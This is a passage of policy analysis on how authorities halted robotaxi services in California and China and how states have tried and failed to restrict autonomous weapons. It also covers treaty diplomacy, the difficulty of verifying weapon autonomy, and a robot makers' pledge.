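California had restricted Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, before the accident that ended its driverless service. In August 2023 a Cruise car collided with a fire engine in San Francisco. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues California's permits for driverless cars, asked Cruise to halve its fleet there, to at most 50 cars by day and 150 by night.

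On 2 October a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the light, and the collision threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then dragged her 20 feet at about 7 mph. Its software had mistaken the crash for a side impact and was pulling the car over, as would have been sensible after a minor collision.

Cruise told reporters that the car had stopped as it should, and showed them a video that ended before the dragging. The DMV said Cruise had shown it the same shortened video, while Cruise insisted it had shown the agency everything, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cruise sidelines entire U.S. robotaxi fleet to focus on rebuilding ‘public trust’* (2023). A law firm that Cruise hired concluded in January 2024 that Cruise's staff had tried to play officials the full video over a poor internet connection, and had not mentioned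 the dragging to them. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023 because it considered the cars unsafe and believed the company had misled it. The order allowed Cruise to keep testing with drivers. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless cars in other states too. The DMV listed the steps Cruise had to complete to get its permits back, but set no date.

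Cruise resumed some tests with drivers in 2024 but never offered driverless rides again. That December, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business after spending more than $10 billion on it, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. In the first nine months of 2023, GM had lost $1.9 billion on Cruise, or about $7 million a day. A company with such losses can't wait long for a permit, so an open-ended suspension may become permanent even if no one intends it to.

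The suspension removed Waymo's main competitor in San Francisco, but robotaxis kept spreading as Waymo expanded. In March 2024 the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, let Waymo extend its service in Los Angeles and the Bay Area and drive at up to 65 mph. According to The Verge's *California gives Waymo the green light to expand robotaxi operations*, the commission refused Los Angeles's request for hearings on disputed facts.

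### China's two freezes on new permits

Chinese regulators have twice stopped the whole industry from growing. In 2024 residents of Wuhan protested against Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, because they feared that taxi drivers would lose their jobs. Late that year regulators froze approvals to calm the public and did not resume them until early 2025, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. They published no condition for ending the freeze. WeRide and Pony.ai raised money that autumn by listing their shares in New York.

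The second freeze followed a breakdown in Wuhan, where more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go cars stopped in the streets on the evening of 31 March 2026. Baidu had over 500 cars in the city, according to AFP's *Táxis-robôs param na China por aparente 'falha técnica', diz polícia* (2026), so either the fault affected only part of the fleet or many cars were parked at the time. According to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), one passenger said that his emergency-button calls kept disconnecting and that he rang customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered.

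People outside Baidu still know little about the fault. In a preliminary statement, the police blamed a "system fault". Ifeng describes a failure of the cloud system, the remote computers that the cars connect to, and a customer service agent told a passenger that the network had failed. An industry insider quoted by FintecDaily thought the cars had detected a problem and stopped because their safety rules required it. These accounts could all be true, because a car may be programmed to stop when it loses a connection it depends on. But none of them explains why so many cars lost the connection together, or why they stopped in traffic lanes instead of at the roadside.

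Hoje Macau's *Wuhan* (2026) reports no accidents or injuries, but the South Korean newspaper ETNews (2026) reports rear-end collisions. The police also said nobody was hurt, so any collisions were probably minor.

Apollo Go stopped taking orders in Wuhan the next day. In April three national agencies called in officials from every city with robotaxis or trials and told them to review safety. Regulators then stopped issuing new Level 4 permits, so no company could add cars, begin a new trial or enter another city. Existing services continued. Pony.ai told Reuters that its cars were running normally in four cities and that preparations in two more were on schedule.

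The review ended in late June, and some cities were issuing permits again by 23 July, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). The freeze had lasted about three months. Nobody published what a company had to prove to pass the review. Tessier's *Robotaxis en Chine* (2026) reports that the new permits covered only tests and that each city still had to assess safety itself. One of the first permits went to the company Momenta in Shenzhen, where the local government had just lowered the barriers to entry.

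Apollo Go resumed service in Wuhan in early August, after a four-month halt, in three districts with quieter roads. In one of them, passengers could order a car but waited a long time for it. A Wuhan transport official had promised on 2 April to publish the results of the investigation, but in July The Straits Times reported that neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the cause. By early September, Baidu had not published details of its repairs either. Passengers therefore can't tell whether Baidu has fixed the fault or only moved the cars to places where it would do less harm.

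Baidu expanded abroad, where the freeze did not apply, while its Wuhan cars were off the road. It began road tests in London in late July, according to TechNode's *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time* (2026), and in August its driverless cars in Dubai became available through Uber.

### Waymo's stoppage in San Francisco and the freeway ban

Three months before the Wuhan breakdown, Waymo's cars blocked streets in San Francisco during the power cut of 20 December 2025, when too many of them sent remote staff requests for confirmation at once. Waymo suspended its rides that evening and resumed them the next day. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) calls the two events similar, though San Francisco's was less dramatic. California did not freeze any permits. Elon Musk announced that the power cut had not affected Tesla's cars, but those had human drivers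 on board.

California may have reacted more calmly because the cause was obvious and Waymo explained the problem and its remedy within days. The state also regulates one company at a time, so Waymo's mistake did not threaten its competitors. That approach can leave shared weaknesses in place, such as the reliance on remote staff at all seven companies in Senator Markey's inquiry. Regulators could have tested this weakness at a much lower cost than a freeze by asking each company to flood its remote staff with requests from 20 cars on a closed course and show what the cars did.

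The DMV intervened in November 2026, after Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into roadworks. Waymo had voluntarily taken its cars off freeways in May, the same week it suspended service in four southern cities because of flooding (SFist, 2026). In June it recalled 3,871 cars. According to the recall notice, as reported in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* (2026), the cars sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The cars returned to freeways in July.

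On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on a freeway. The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, effective 11 November, and announced the ban on 17 November. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets, although California could not require this. The cars continue to carry passengers on city streets.

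To end the freeway ban, Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations, and the DMV will review the evidence, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo can meet this condition during the ban because it is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, as Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. But the DMV has not said how much evidence is enough. Waymo would have to pass about 3,000 construction zones without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that its cars wrongly enter fewer than one in 1,000. The ban was still in force on 20 November.

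Other companies have not slowed down. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Aurora plans to have 200 more driverless trucks in operation by the end of 2026, and 30,000 on American highways by 2030.

| Halt | Trigger | Who ordered it | What stopped | Length | Exit condition | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Test car killed a pedestrian | Uber, then Arizona's governor | Uber's road tests | Nine months; permanent in Arizona | None published in Arizona; Uber got permission in Pennsylvania | Toyota and Nvidia paused; Waymo opened a paid service |
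| Cruise, 2023 | Car dragged a pedestrian; DMV believed Cruise had misled it | DMV in California; Cruise elsewhere | Cruise's driverless cars | Never resumed | Steps set by the DMV | Waymo expanded |
| China, 2024–25 | Protests over jobs | Chinese regulators | New permits | Several months | None published | Pony.ai and WeRide listed in New York |
| San Francisco, December 2025 | Power cut | Waymo | Waymo's rides in the city | About a day | None; Waymo decided | Carried on |
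| China, 2026 | Over 100 cars stopped in Wuhan | Chinese regulators | New permits; Apollo Go in Wuhan | About three months; four in Wuhan | Safety review with unpublished criteria | Kept existing fleets running |
| California freeways, November 2026 | Cars entered roadworks; one tried to pass police | DMV in California; Waymo elsewhere | Waymo's driverless cars on freeways | In force on 20 November | Published, without a numerical standard | Aurora planned more trucks |

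### What a halt costs in lives

Taking driverless cars off the road when they are safer than human drivers can get people hurt, because their passengers go back to cars that people drive. In 2025, Waymo's researchers published a comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covering 56.7 million driverless miles. They used police records to estimate how often human drivers crash in the same cities, correcting for unreported injuries, and counted all of Waymo's crashes, regardless of who caused them. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, but there were so few of these crashes that the true reduction could have been anywhere from 39% to 99%.

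Waymo's later figures are better still. *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (CBS News, 2025) reports that in November 2025 the company claimed a 91% reduction in serious-injury crashes. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that by November 2026 it was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. The insurer Swiss Re instead compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo's cars led to two injury claims, where human drivers would have been expected to cause 26. Waymo employees co-wrote that study too, so the company helped produce all of these figures.

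Raw crash counts can give the opposite impression. Land Line reports that Waymo's cars were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes that California recorded in 2026 up to 19 November. But Waymo also runs most of the state's driverless cars. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that accidents involving Waymo in Los Angeles had tripled in a year, but that its crash rate per million miles was falling.

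The comparisons have two more serious limits. The human average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars without automatic braking, so Waymo's advantage over a sober driver in a new car is probably smaller. Waymo's record also comes mostly from city streets, because it began carrying passengers on California's freeways only in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). A good city record is weak evidence of safety in freeway construction zones, so the DMV could accept all of Waymo's figures and still impose the ban.

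We can roughly estimate how many more injuries and deaths a complete halt would cause. At the national injury rate, human drivers would injure about three people over the 4 million miles that Waymo's cars drive each week. If Waymo's cars injure 82% fewer, they prevent about 2.5 injuries a week. But they drive nearly half their miles empty, so passengers driving themselves would cover only about half the distance, and the cars would prevent roughly one injury a week. At the national death rate, human drivers would kill about two people a year over Waymo's full mileage. A halt of a few months would therefore probably lead to some additional injuries but less than one additional death.

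A halt could do much more harm if it delayed the technology for years. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared letting driverless cars on to the roads once they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. The early start saved more lives in nearly all of the hundreds of possible futures they considered, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands over several decades.

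Suppose, to simplify, that 40,000 Americans die on the roads each year and driverless cars take over a tenth of the traffic. The cars start out 10% safer than human drivers and improve steadily to 90% safer over ten years. On average they are 50% safer, so they save 2,000 lives a year, or 20,000 in all. A country that keeps them off the roads until they are 90% safer saves none of those lives, and it may wait longer than ten years if the cars need experience on real roads to improve.

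RAND's argument applies only to cars that are already safer than human drivers, and in 2018 Uber had no evidence that its cars were. They had driven themselves about 3 million miles when one killed Herzberg, whereas human drivers average one death per 92 million miles. A single death can be bad luck, but a fleet as safe as human drivers would have had only about a 3% chance of causing one in that distance. The argument is also weaker if engineers can improve the cars on closed courses, or if a bad accident turns the public against them for years. It is a good reason not to wait for perfect cars, but it does little to rule out a short halt to correct a known fault.

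### Jobs and mass failures

The Wuhan protesters would have had reason to worry even if every Apollo Go car had been safe. If 500 cars each give 20 rides a day, they do the work of 500 drivers who give 20 rides a day, or about 670 who give 15. Safer cars may replace drivers sooner, because passengers and regulators accept them more readily. The 2024 freeze kept new cars from taking drivers' customers for some months, but left the existing cars in place. It could help drivers in the longer term only if they or the government used the time to arrange other work or compensation. Passengers lost the chance of more, and perhaps cheaper, rides.

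Supporters of driverless cars can reply that societies rarely ban a safer machine to preserve a job, and that people also lose jobs to machines nobody thinks of halting. This is a fair objection to a permanent ban but a weaker one to a slower rollout, because 500 drivers who lose their jobs over five years have a better chance of finding other work than 500 who lose them in one summer.

A fleet can also be safe on average and still fail badly on one day. Baidu (2026) reports one airbag deployment for every 14.4 million kilometres that its driverless cars travel. A car that stops in a traffic lane doesn't set off its airbag, so the Wuhan breakdown barely affects that figure. ETNews cites the Chinese technology site 36Kr, which pointed out that a safe stop for one car can become a danger to a city when dozens of cars stop together. Assessing the risk of such correlated failures requires different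 evidence from a crash rate.

Suppose a large fleet prevents ten deaths a year compared with human drivers, but once in ten years a faulty update kills 50 people in one evening. Over the decade the fleet still saves 50 lives, so someone who counts only deaths should want to keep it. A city might reasonably hesitate, because its hospitals can treat ten crash victims a year much more easily than hundreds of injured people in one night. The city also couldn't judge from two good years how likely such an evening was. But a permanent halt would give up the 50 lives. Staged updates, and limits on how many cars depend on one network, would reduce the danger while sacrificing fewer lives.

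### Why the halts were possible, and why they ended

The authorities could act quickly because most of these companies needed their permission. The DMV could suspend Cruise's permits without a new law or a trial. Arizona had no permits to withdraw, so its governor had to intervene, which he did eight days after Herzberg's death. Chinese regulators could stop fleets from growing just by no longer issuing permits, without having to find or seize any cars.

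Anyone on the street can also see what a driverless car does. A bystander's video of a Waymo car trying to pass the police spread widely before California announced its ban, and people in Wuhan called the police about the stopped cars. But the DMV needed Cruise's own recording to learn exactly how the car had dragged the woman, and no bystander can explain what went wrong in Baidu's computers.

Robotaxis were also easier to halt because regulators had few companies to watch. Waymo, Cruise and a handful of others ran nearly all of America's robotaxis. Passengers could also take another taxi when one service stopped. A halt on cars that millions of people owned and used to get to work would meet much more resistance.

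In each case one authority could act without waiting for other governments to agree. But it had no power beyond its borders. China couldn't stop Baidu in Dubai, and California's restrictions affected Waymo in Phoenix only because Waymo chose to follow them there. Local governments had less influence than they wanted. When Los Angeles requested hearings, for example, the state refused. Under California's new rules, emergency officials can tell a company to clear its cars from an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Such an order may prevent an accident that would lead to a longer halt.

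The halts ended for different reasons. Uber made its operating domain so small that Pennsylvania was willing to let it return. Cruise lost its owner's support before it regained its permits. China's government wanted Chinese companies to compete with Waymo for the world market, and every month without permits made that harder. Cities also had a reason to reopen early, because a robotaxi company refused by one city could take its cars and jobs to another. Investors welcomed the restart, and Pony.ai's shares rose 5.4% in Hong Kong on 23 July, the day Bloomberg reported that permits had resumed.

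After Uber's crash, federal investigators published a detailed account of what had gone wrong and what the company had changed, but they completed it eleven months after the cars had returned to the road. The investigators were independent of Uber and Arizona, and were not responsible for issuing permits or promoting the industry. In Wuhan, the city ran the investigation, and it had made itself the largest test area for Baidu's cars.

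## What happened when states tried to halt autonomous weapons

A halt on autonomous weapons depends on states agreeing to restrict themselves, because armies don't need anyone's permission to use them. California, by contrast, could take Waymo's cars off its freeways because Waymo needs the state's permission to drive there. Diplomats have discussed an agreement on autonomous weapons since 2013. In November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to write a text, and in the meantime no state has to stop developing, buying or using these weapons.

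### Heyns's call for a moratorium

Christof Heyns, a South African law professor, investigated unlawful killings for the UN Human Rights Council. In a 2013 report, he asked every state to declare a national moratorium on testing, producing, acquiring, transferring and using autonomous weapons until states had agreed internationally on how to treat them.

Heyns doubted that a machine could make the judgements the laws of war require, such as whether a wounded soldier is trying to surrender. He also thought machines should not have the power of life and death over people, even if they made fewer mistakes than soldiers. Finally, he argued that governments might go to war more readily if none of their own troops could die. This last argument applies equally to remotely operated drones, which he was not asking anyone to give up.

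He wanted the moratorium early, before armies came to depend on the weapons, and praised the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 as a possible start. No major military power declared one. Britain told the Council that existing law was sufficient. The condition for ending the moratorium was also flawed, because a state that paused alone would have had to wait for an agreement that rivals still developing the weapons could delay indefinitely.

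### From expert meetings to an agreed text

Later that year, states took the question to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties. The convention consists of a short main treaty and separate protocols on particular weapons, such as mines and incendiary bombs. Each protocol binds only the states that join it. Experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In December 2016 the parties set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts and gave it ten days of meetings in 2017, as Stop Killer Robots (2017), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, reported.

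In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. They agreed that international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and others in war, applies fully to autonomous weapons, that people remain responsible for what the weapons do, and that any new measures should not hamper peaceful uses of the technology. The United States (2020) called the principle on humanitarian law "foundational". None of the principles bans a weapon, so an army could accept all eleven and still use a drone that finds and attacks soldiers on its own, if its lawyers thought that lawful.

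In 2023 the parties gave the experts a more specific task, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). Elements are provisions that a later text might contain, and an instrument can be anything from a binding treaty to a non-binding statement of intent. The experts finished on 4 September 2026.

The best public account of the result is 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news article based on the conference documents. The elements describe a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator intervening. They exclude cases where the person planning the attack chooses the specific target and time, so a drone that follows a vehicle its pilot has marked would probably not count. Under the elements, states should keep autonomous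 weapons under responsible human command, limit their targets, area, duration and scale of use, and be able to switch them off where feasible.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) objected that the experts had mostly restated general principles and had not agreed on any prohibition. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and those whose behaviour their users can't predict. The final text omitted the second ban, although it had wide support. Stop Killer Robots blamed the United States, Russia and their allies for trying to weaken the document, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*.

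### What a single objection can do

The CCW's parties adopt proposals by consensus, without a vote. The president asks whether anyone objects, and the proposal passes if nobody does. If each of the 128 parties had a 1% chance of objecting, independently of the others, a proposal would pass 28% of the time. In practice, the objections come from a few states. Human Rights Watch (2024), which helped found Stop Killer Robots, says India, Israel, Russia and the United States have repeatedly blocked treaty negotiations.

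A party can also object to procedure. In March 2022 Russia refused to accept the agenda for the experts' meeting, so the experts could only meet informally. The shortened annual meeting that scheduled the 2026 talks lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. At the Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, the parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, so they could not formally review how well states were following existing rules on mines and other weapons.

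States that defend consensus argue that rules on autonomous weapons will do little unless the countries that can build these weapons accept the rules. Japan took this view in 2024, saying that the states with the most advanced technology had to take part. The veto that each state has under consensus keeps those countries in the talks, but it also allows a state that gains from delay to attend every meeting for ten years without agreeing to any limits on itself.

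### Who wants a treaty, and who doesn't

On 29 October 2026 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, which decides by majority, called on the CCW's parties to move on to negotiating an instrument on autonomous weapons. The resolution received 163 votes in favour, and nine states, including China, abstained. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, though the United States had voted for the committee's first resolution on the subject in 2023.

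The 163 votes overstate the support for a treaty, because a state can vote to negotiate "an instrument" without promising that it will be binding. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that by September, 76 states, 70 of them parties to the CCW, had said they were ready to start negotiations. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 states that spoke in favour of a treaty during the November conference.

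Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed in a paper of 13 November that negotiations on a binding protocol begin at once. They argued that negotiators could settle the remaining disagreements during the talks, without another round of general discussion. Brazil's ambassador complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy, according to Khaama Press.

The main disagreement is whether existing law is specific enough. For example, the law forbids indiscriminate attacks, but it doesn't specify whether a drone released to find tanks may search ten square kilometres for an hour or a thousand for a week. The ICRC wants binding limits on factors such as area, duration and types of target, so that commanders don't each decide for themselves how much uncertainty is acceptable.

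The United States replied in a paper of 4 November that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that the proper use of autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians. It preferred a non-binding text, which states could apply without waiting for ratification and revise as technology and tactics changed. This argument has some force, because a search area that is safe in an empty desert would be far too large in a suburb, and fixed numerical limits could soon be out of date. But a government can also easily abandon a non-binding text, and will be most tempted to do so during a war, when the limits matter most.

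The United States also doubts that treaty talks would succeed. A State Department spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that negotiating with "such fundamental divergences in our understandings and purposes" was likely to fail, and that states should first clarify how existing law applies. The United States has defended the CCW as the forum for this work because CCW delegations regularly include military, technical and legal experts.

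Russia argued in a 2017 working paper that a ban on autonomous weapons was premature because no working examples existed, and that a ban would be difficult because civilian and military technology are hard to separate. The first argument is much weaker now that armies use drones with a good deal of autonomy, but the second is still correct. Russia also maintains that existing law is sufficient and that each state should decide how humans control its weapons.

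Israel has argued that autonomous weapons could strike more precisely and so harm fewer civilians, and that states should assess each weapon separately instead of banning a whole category. The fair comparison, as with Arkin's case for law-abiding robots, is with remotely operated weapons, which can be just as precise.

China told the experts in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. Under its very narrow definition, a weapon would count only if, among other things, nobody could stop it once it had started and it could teach itself to do more than people expected. Few generals would want such a weapon, so China could accept this ban and give up almost nothing.

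Ukraine wants both autonomous drones and rules for AI in weapons. President Volodymyr Zelensky told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the world urgently needed such rules. In 2023 Mykhailo Fedorov, then his digital minister, had called fully autonomous attack drones "a logical and inevitable next step". Ukraine can sincerely want both while under invasion, because rules that bind everyone would protect it, but stopping on its own would help Russia.

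### What the November conference decided

The Seventh Review Conference ran in Geneva from 16 November to the early hours of Saturday 21 November. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "develop" a text instead. The table compares the decision with the proposals that 日本時事新聞 found in the conference papers.

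| | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| The seven states | A new protocol | Draft for the annual meeting in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| A proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft for the annual meeting in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted | An instrument whose legal nature remains open | Report to the annual meeting in 2028 | 10 a year |

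Under the adopted text, the experts must write, by consensus, an instrument that sets out how humanitarian law applies to lethal autonomous weapons and how states should put it into practice. They must also consider whether the law needs further development. Their 2028 report will recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group must adopt the report by consensus too, so any party can block a recommendation for a binding protocol. The next session begins on 1 March 2027.

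This is a small advance, because the experts previously had only to formulate elements and must now turn them into a complete text. Anews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted states to conclude such an instrument by the end of 2026. Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International described the decision as "pushing the can down the road for two more years" in Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026).

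Both descriptions are fair, but they concern the prospects for a treaty. The conference failed completely as an attempt at a halt. The parties could have agreed to hold off on using weapons that target people while the experts worked, much as biologists held off on some DNA experiments in 1974, but the decision includes no such agreement.

### A treaty without the opponents

Supporters of a treaty could stop waiting for consensus. Stop Killer Robots (2026) points to Article 8 of the CCW, under which a majority of the parties can have the UN convene a conference on a new protocol. A majority is 65 parties, and 70 had already said they were ready to negotiate. But declaring readiness commits a state to less than formally requesting a conference that Washington and Moscow oppose. Article 8 also provides for agreement "with the full participation of all States represented", which opponents could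 interpret as another requirement for consensus.

States could instead negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as they did with landmines. In May 1996 the CCW's parties restricted anti-personnel mines but could not agree to ban them. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return within 14 months to sign a ban. When they met in Oslo to settle the text, they could decide by a two-thirds vote, and they refused the exceptions the United States wanted for its mines. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa.

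A treaty can influence countries that refuse to sign it. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but legal trade in the mines almost stopped. The United States has hardly used them since 1991, although it gave some to Ukraine in 2024. Members of the treaty destroyed more than 50 million mines from their stockpiles. Recorded casualties fell from over 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013, partly because teams were clearing old minefields, before new wars pushed the number up again.

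A treaty can also lose members when they feel threatened. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have all left the landmine treaty since 2025 because Russia, which had never joined, seemed likely to use mines against them. The same countries would have reason to avoid an autonomous weapons treaty that Russia did not join. Such a treaty would mainly bind its supporters, but if Germany joined, it would limit what the German drone maker Helsing could build and sell.

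The General Assembly could also start negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons. None of the nine countries with nuclear weapons has joined that treaty. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons might gain more from such a vote, because dozens of countries can make armed drones and many haven't yet decided how much to let the drones do alone.

### Why an inspector can't see autonomy

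A member of a treaty on autonomous weapons would have to show that its machines do not make a certain decision. This is much harder than proving compliance with the landmine treaty, whose members can count their mines and blow them up in front of witnesses.

Suppose a brigade declares that its 1,000 drones are remotely operated, and inspectors visit. They open one drone and find a camera, four motors, a radio and a small computer. The army says the computer keeps the drone on course towards a vehicle the pilot has marked. A drone that chose its own target could have the same parts, so the inspectors ask to read the software.

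An army has a good reason to refuse to let inspectors examine its drones' software, because anyone who knows how a drone recognises tanks could use that knowledge to disguise them. If the army agrees, the inspectors learn only what software was on the drone when they examined it. A technician could load another program before the next mission and restore the old one afterwards. The inspectors could insist on a sealed chip that accepts only approved software, but the army would then have to trust a foreign chip in battle and ask for approval whenever the drones needed an update to counter new enemy jamming.

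Even inspecting a drone's software may not show whether it is meant to avoid people or attack them, because both tasks require it to recognise people. The difference may be one line of code that tells the drone whether to turn away or keep going.

Watching an attack doesn't help much either, because a video of a drone hitting a lorry looks the same whether a pilot or a program picked the lorry. The absence of a radio signal doesn't prove that a program chose the target, since a pilot may have marked it before the link failed or may be steering through an optical fibre. In 2021 a UN panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, programmed to attack without a link to an operator, had been part of an attack on retreating fighters in Libya the year before. The manufacturer insisted that a person always had to approve the target. Five years later, outsiders still don't know whether the drones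 selected any targets by themselves.

In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested that states prove human control with records. For every attack, the weapon system would store what the operator saw and ordered, and when. A computer would turn this record into a short code, called a hash, which would change if anyone altered even one character of the record. The army would immediately deposit the code with the treaty's inspectors and keep the record secret. If anyone later questioned the attack, the army would hand over the record, and the inspectors would check it against the code.

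If inspectors had a complete list of attacks, they could catch a country that cheated often by checking a small sample, without seeing most of the army's secrets. If 1% of attacks had no human order behind them, checking 100 at random would give inspectors a 63% chance of finding at least one, and checking 300 would give them a 95% chance.

But the army writes the list and can leave out attacks it wants to hide. To find these, inspectors would have to check the list against every burnt-out vehicle along a front where thousands of drones fly each day and artillery does some of the damage. They would also have trouble with accidental gaps, because an operator's computer may be destroyed an hour after the attack.

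An unaltered record may also prove less than it seems to. The hash shows that nobody changed the record after depositing it, but an army could have fabricated it beforehand. And if an operator approves 30 targets in a minute by pressing a button each time the software suggests one, the record will contain 30 human orders. Inspectors could set a minimum time per decision, but they can't tell whether the operator spent that time thinking. Records of commands are therefore more useful for investigating one suspicious attack, or for an army that wants to supervise its own units, than for proving to an enemy that a whole country has stopped using autonomous weapons.

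### Why blinding lasers were easier to ban

Supporters of a treaty often answer that states have banned a weapon before anyone used it in war, and without inspectors. In October 1995 the CCW's parties adopted a protocol against laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. The protocol has no inspection system, and 111 states had joined it by May 2026. No army is known to have used such lasers on any scale since 1995.

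Lasers designed to blind people were close to becoming real weapons in 1995. China had offered a portable one for sale that year, and American companies were developing several. The Pentagon had resisted a ban, but it renounced such lasers in September, and consensus on a ban became possible a few weeks later. The United States has moved in the opposite direction on autonomous weapons, voting for the General Assembly committee's resolution in 2023 but against those of 2025 and 2026.

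The Pentagon gave up little in 1995 because rifles could already put enemy soldiers out of action. It could also keep lasers for measuring distances, guiding bombs and damaging sensors, since the protocol covers only weapons designed to blind people, not accidental injuries. Armies expect far more from autonomy than they did from blinding lasers, especially where jamming cuts pilots off from their drones.

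It was also easier to check whether an army had used blinding lasers than whether it had used autonomous weapons. A laser that burns the retina leaves an injury an eye doctor can recognise, and an army would have found it hard to explain a sudden rise in such injuries. An autonomous drone leaves the same wounds as a remotely operated one.

The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people comes closest to meeting the conditions that made the 1995 ban on blinding lasers possible. It is narrow, it appeals to a similar sense of horror, and armies could keep missile defences and drones that attack tanks. States would have found it easier to accept ten years ago, when drones mostly attacked vehicles and buildings. In Ukraine, both armies now send small drones after individual soldiers every day, and with software that finds soldiers without a pilot, both would need far fewer pilots.

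### The robot makers' pledge

In October 2022, six robot makers (Boston Dynamics, Unitree, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics and Open Robotics) voluntarily promised in an open letter not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots or help anyone else do so. They also promised to review, "when possible", what customers planned to do with the robots. The pledge covers both the robots and the software the companies develop for them.

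The pledge is about weapons, whatever the level of autonomy. Mounting a rifle on a four-legged robot would break it even if a soldier steered the robot, but building an autonomous drone for war would not. The signatories added that they did not object to the technology governments already used to defend themselves. They worried mainly that customers would fear their products.

No outside body checks whether the six signatories keep their word. A signatory can act against customers through its terms of sale. Boston Dynamics forbids buyers to use its robots to harm people, and it can enforce this fairly effectively because it sells expensive machines to known companies and can withdraw their software licences. Unitree sells some of its four-legged robots online for a few thousand dollars or less, so it often can't know who will end up with one. Open Robotics had even less control, because the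 free licence of its Robot Operating System lets anyone use it for any purpose.

In May 2024, Chinese soldiers on exercise in Cambodia showed reporters a four-legged robot with a rifle on its back. It looked like one of Unitree's. The company said it did not sell to the Chinese military, which may well be true, since an army can buy from a dealer. A manufacturer's promise can do little to control how a robot is used after it is sold.

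Companies that refused to sign have kept their military customers. Ghost Robotics of Philadelphia sells four-legged robots to the American armed forces, and in 2021 another company displayed one carrying a rifle at an army trade show. In 2024 the South Korean weapons maker LIG Nex1 bought 60% of Ghost Robotics for $240 million.

The six signatories had also asked governments to turn their promise into law. In 2023 Boston Dynamics supported a bill in Massachusetts, its home state, that would have made it illegal to arm such robots. The bill exempted Pentagon contractors, and the legislature ended its session without passing it.
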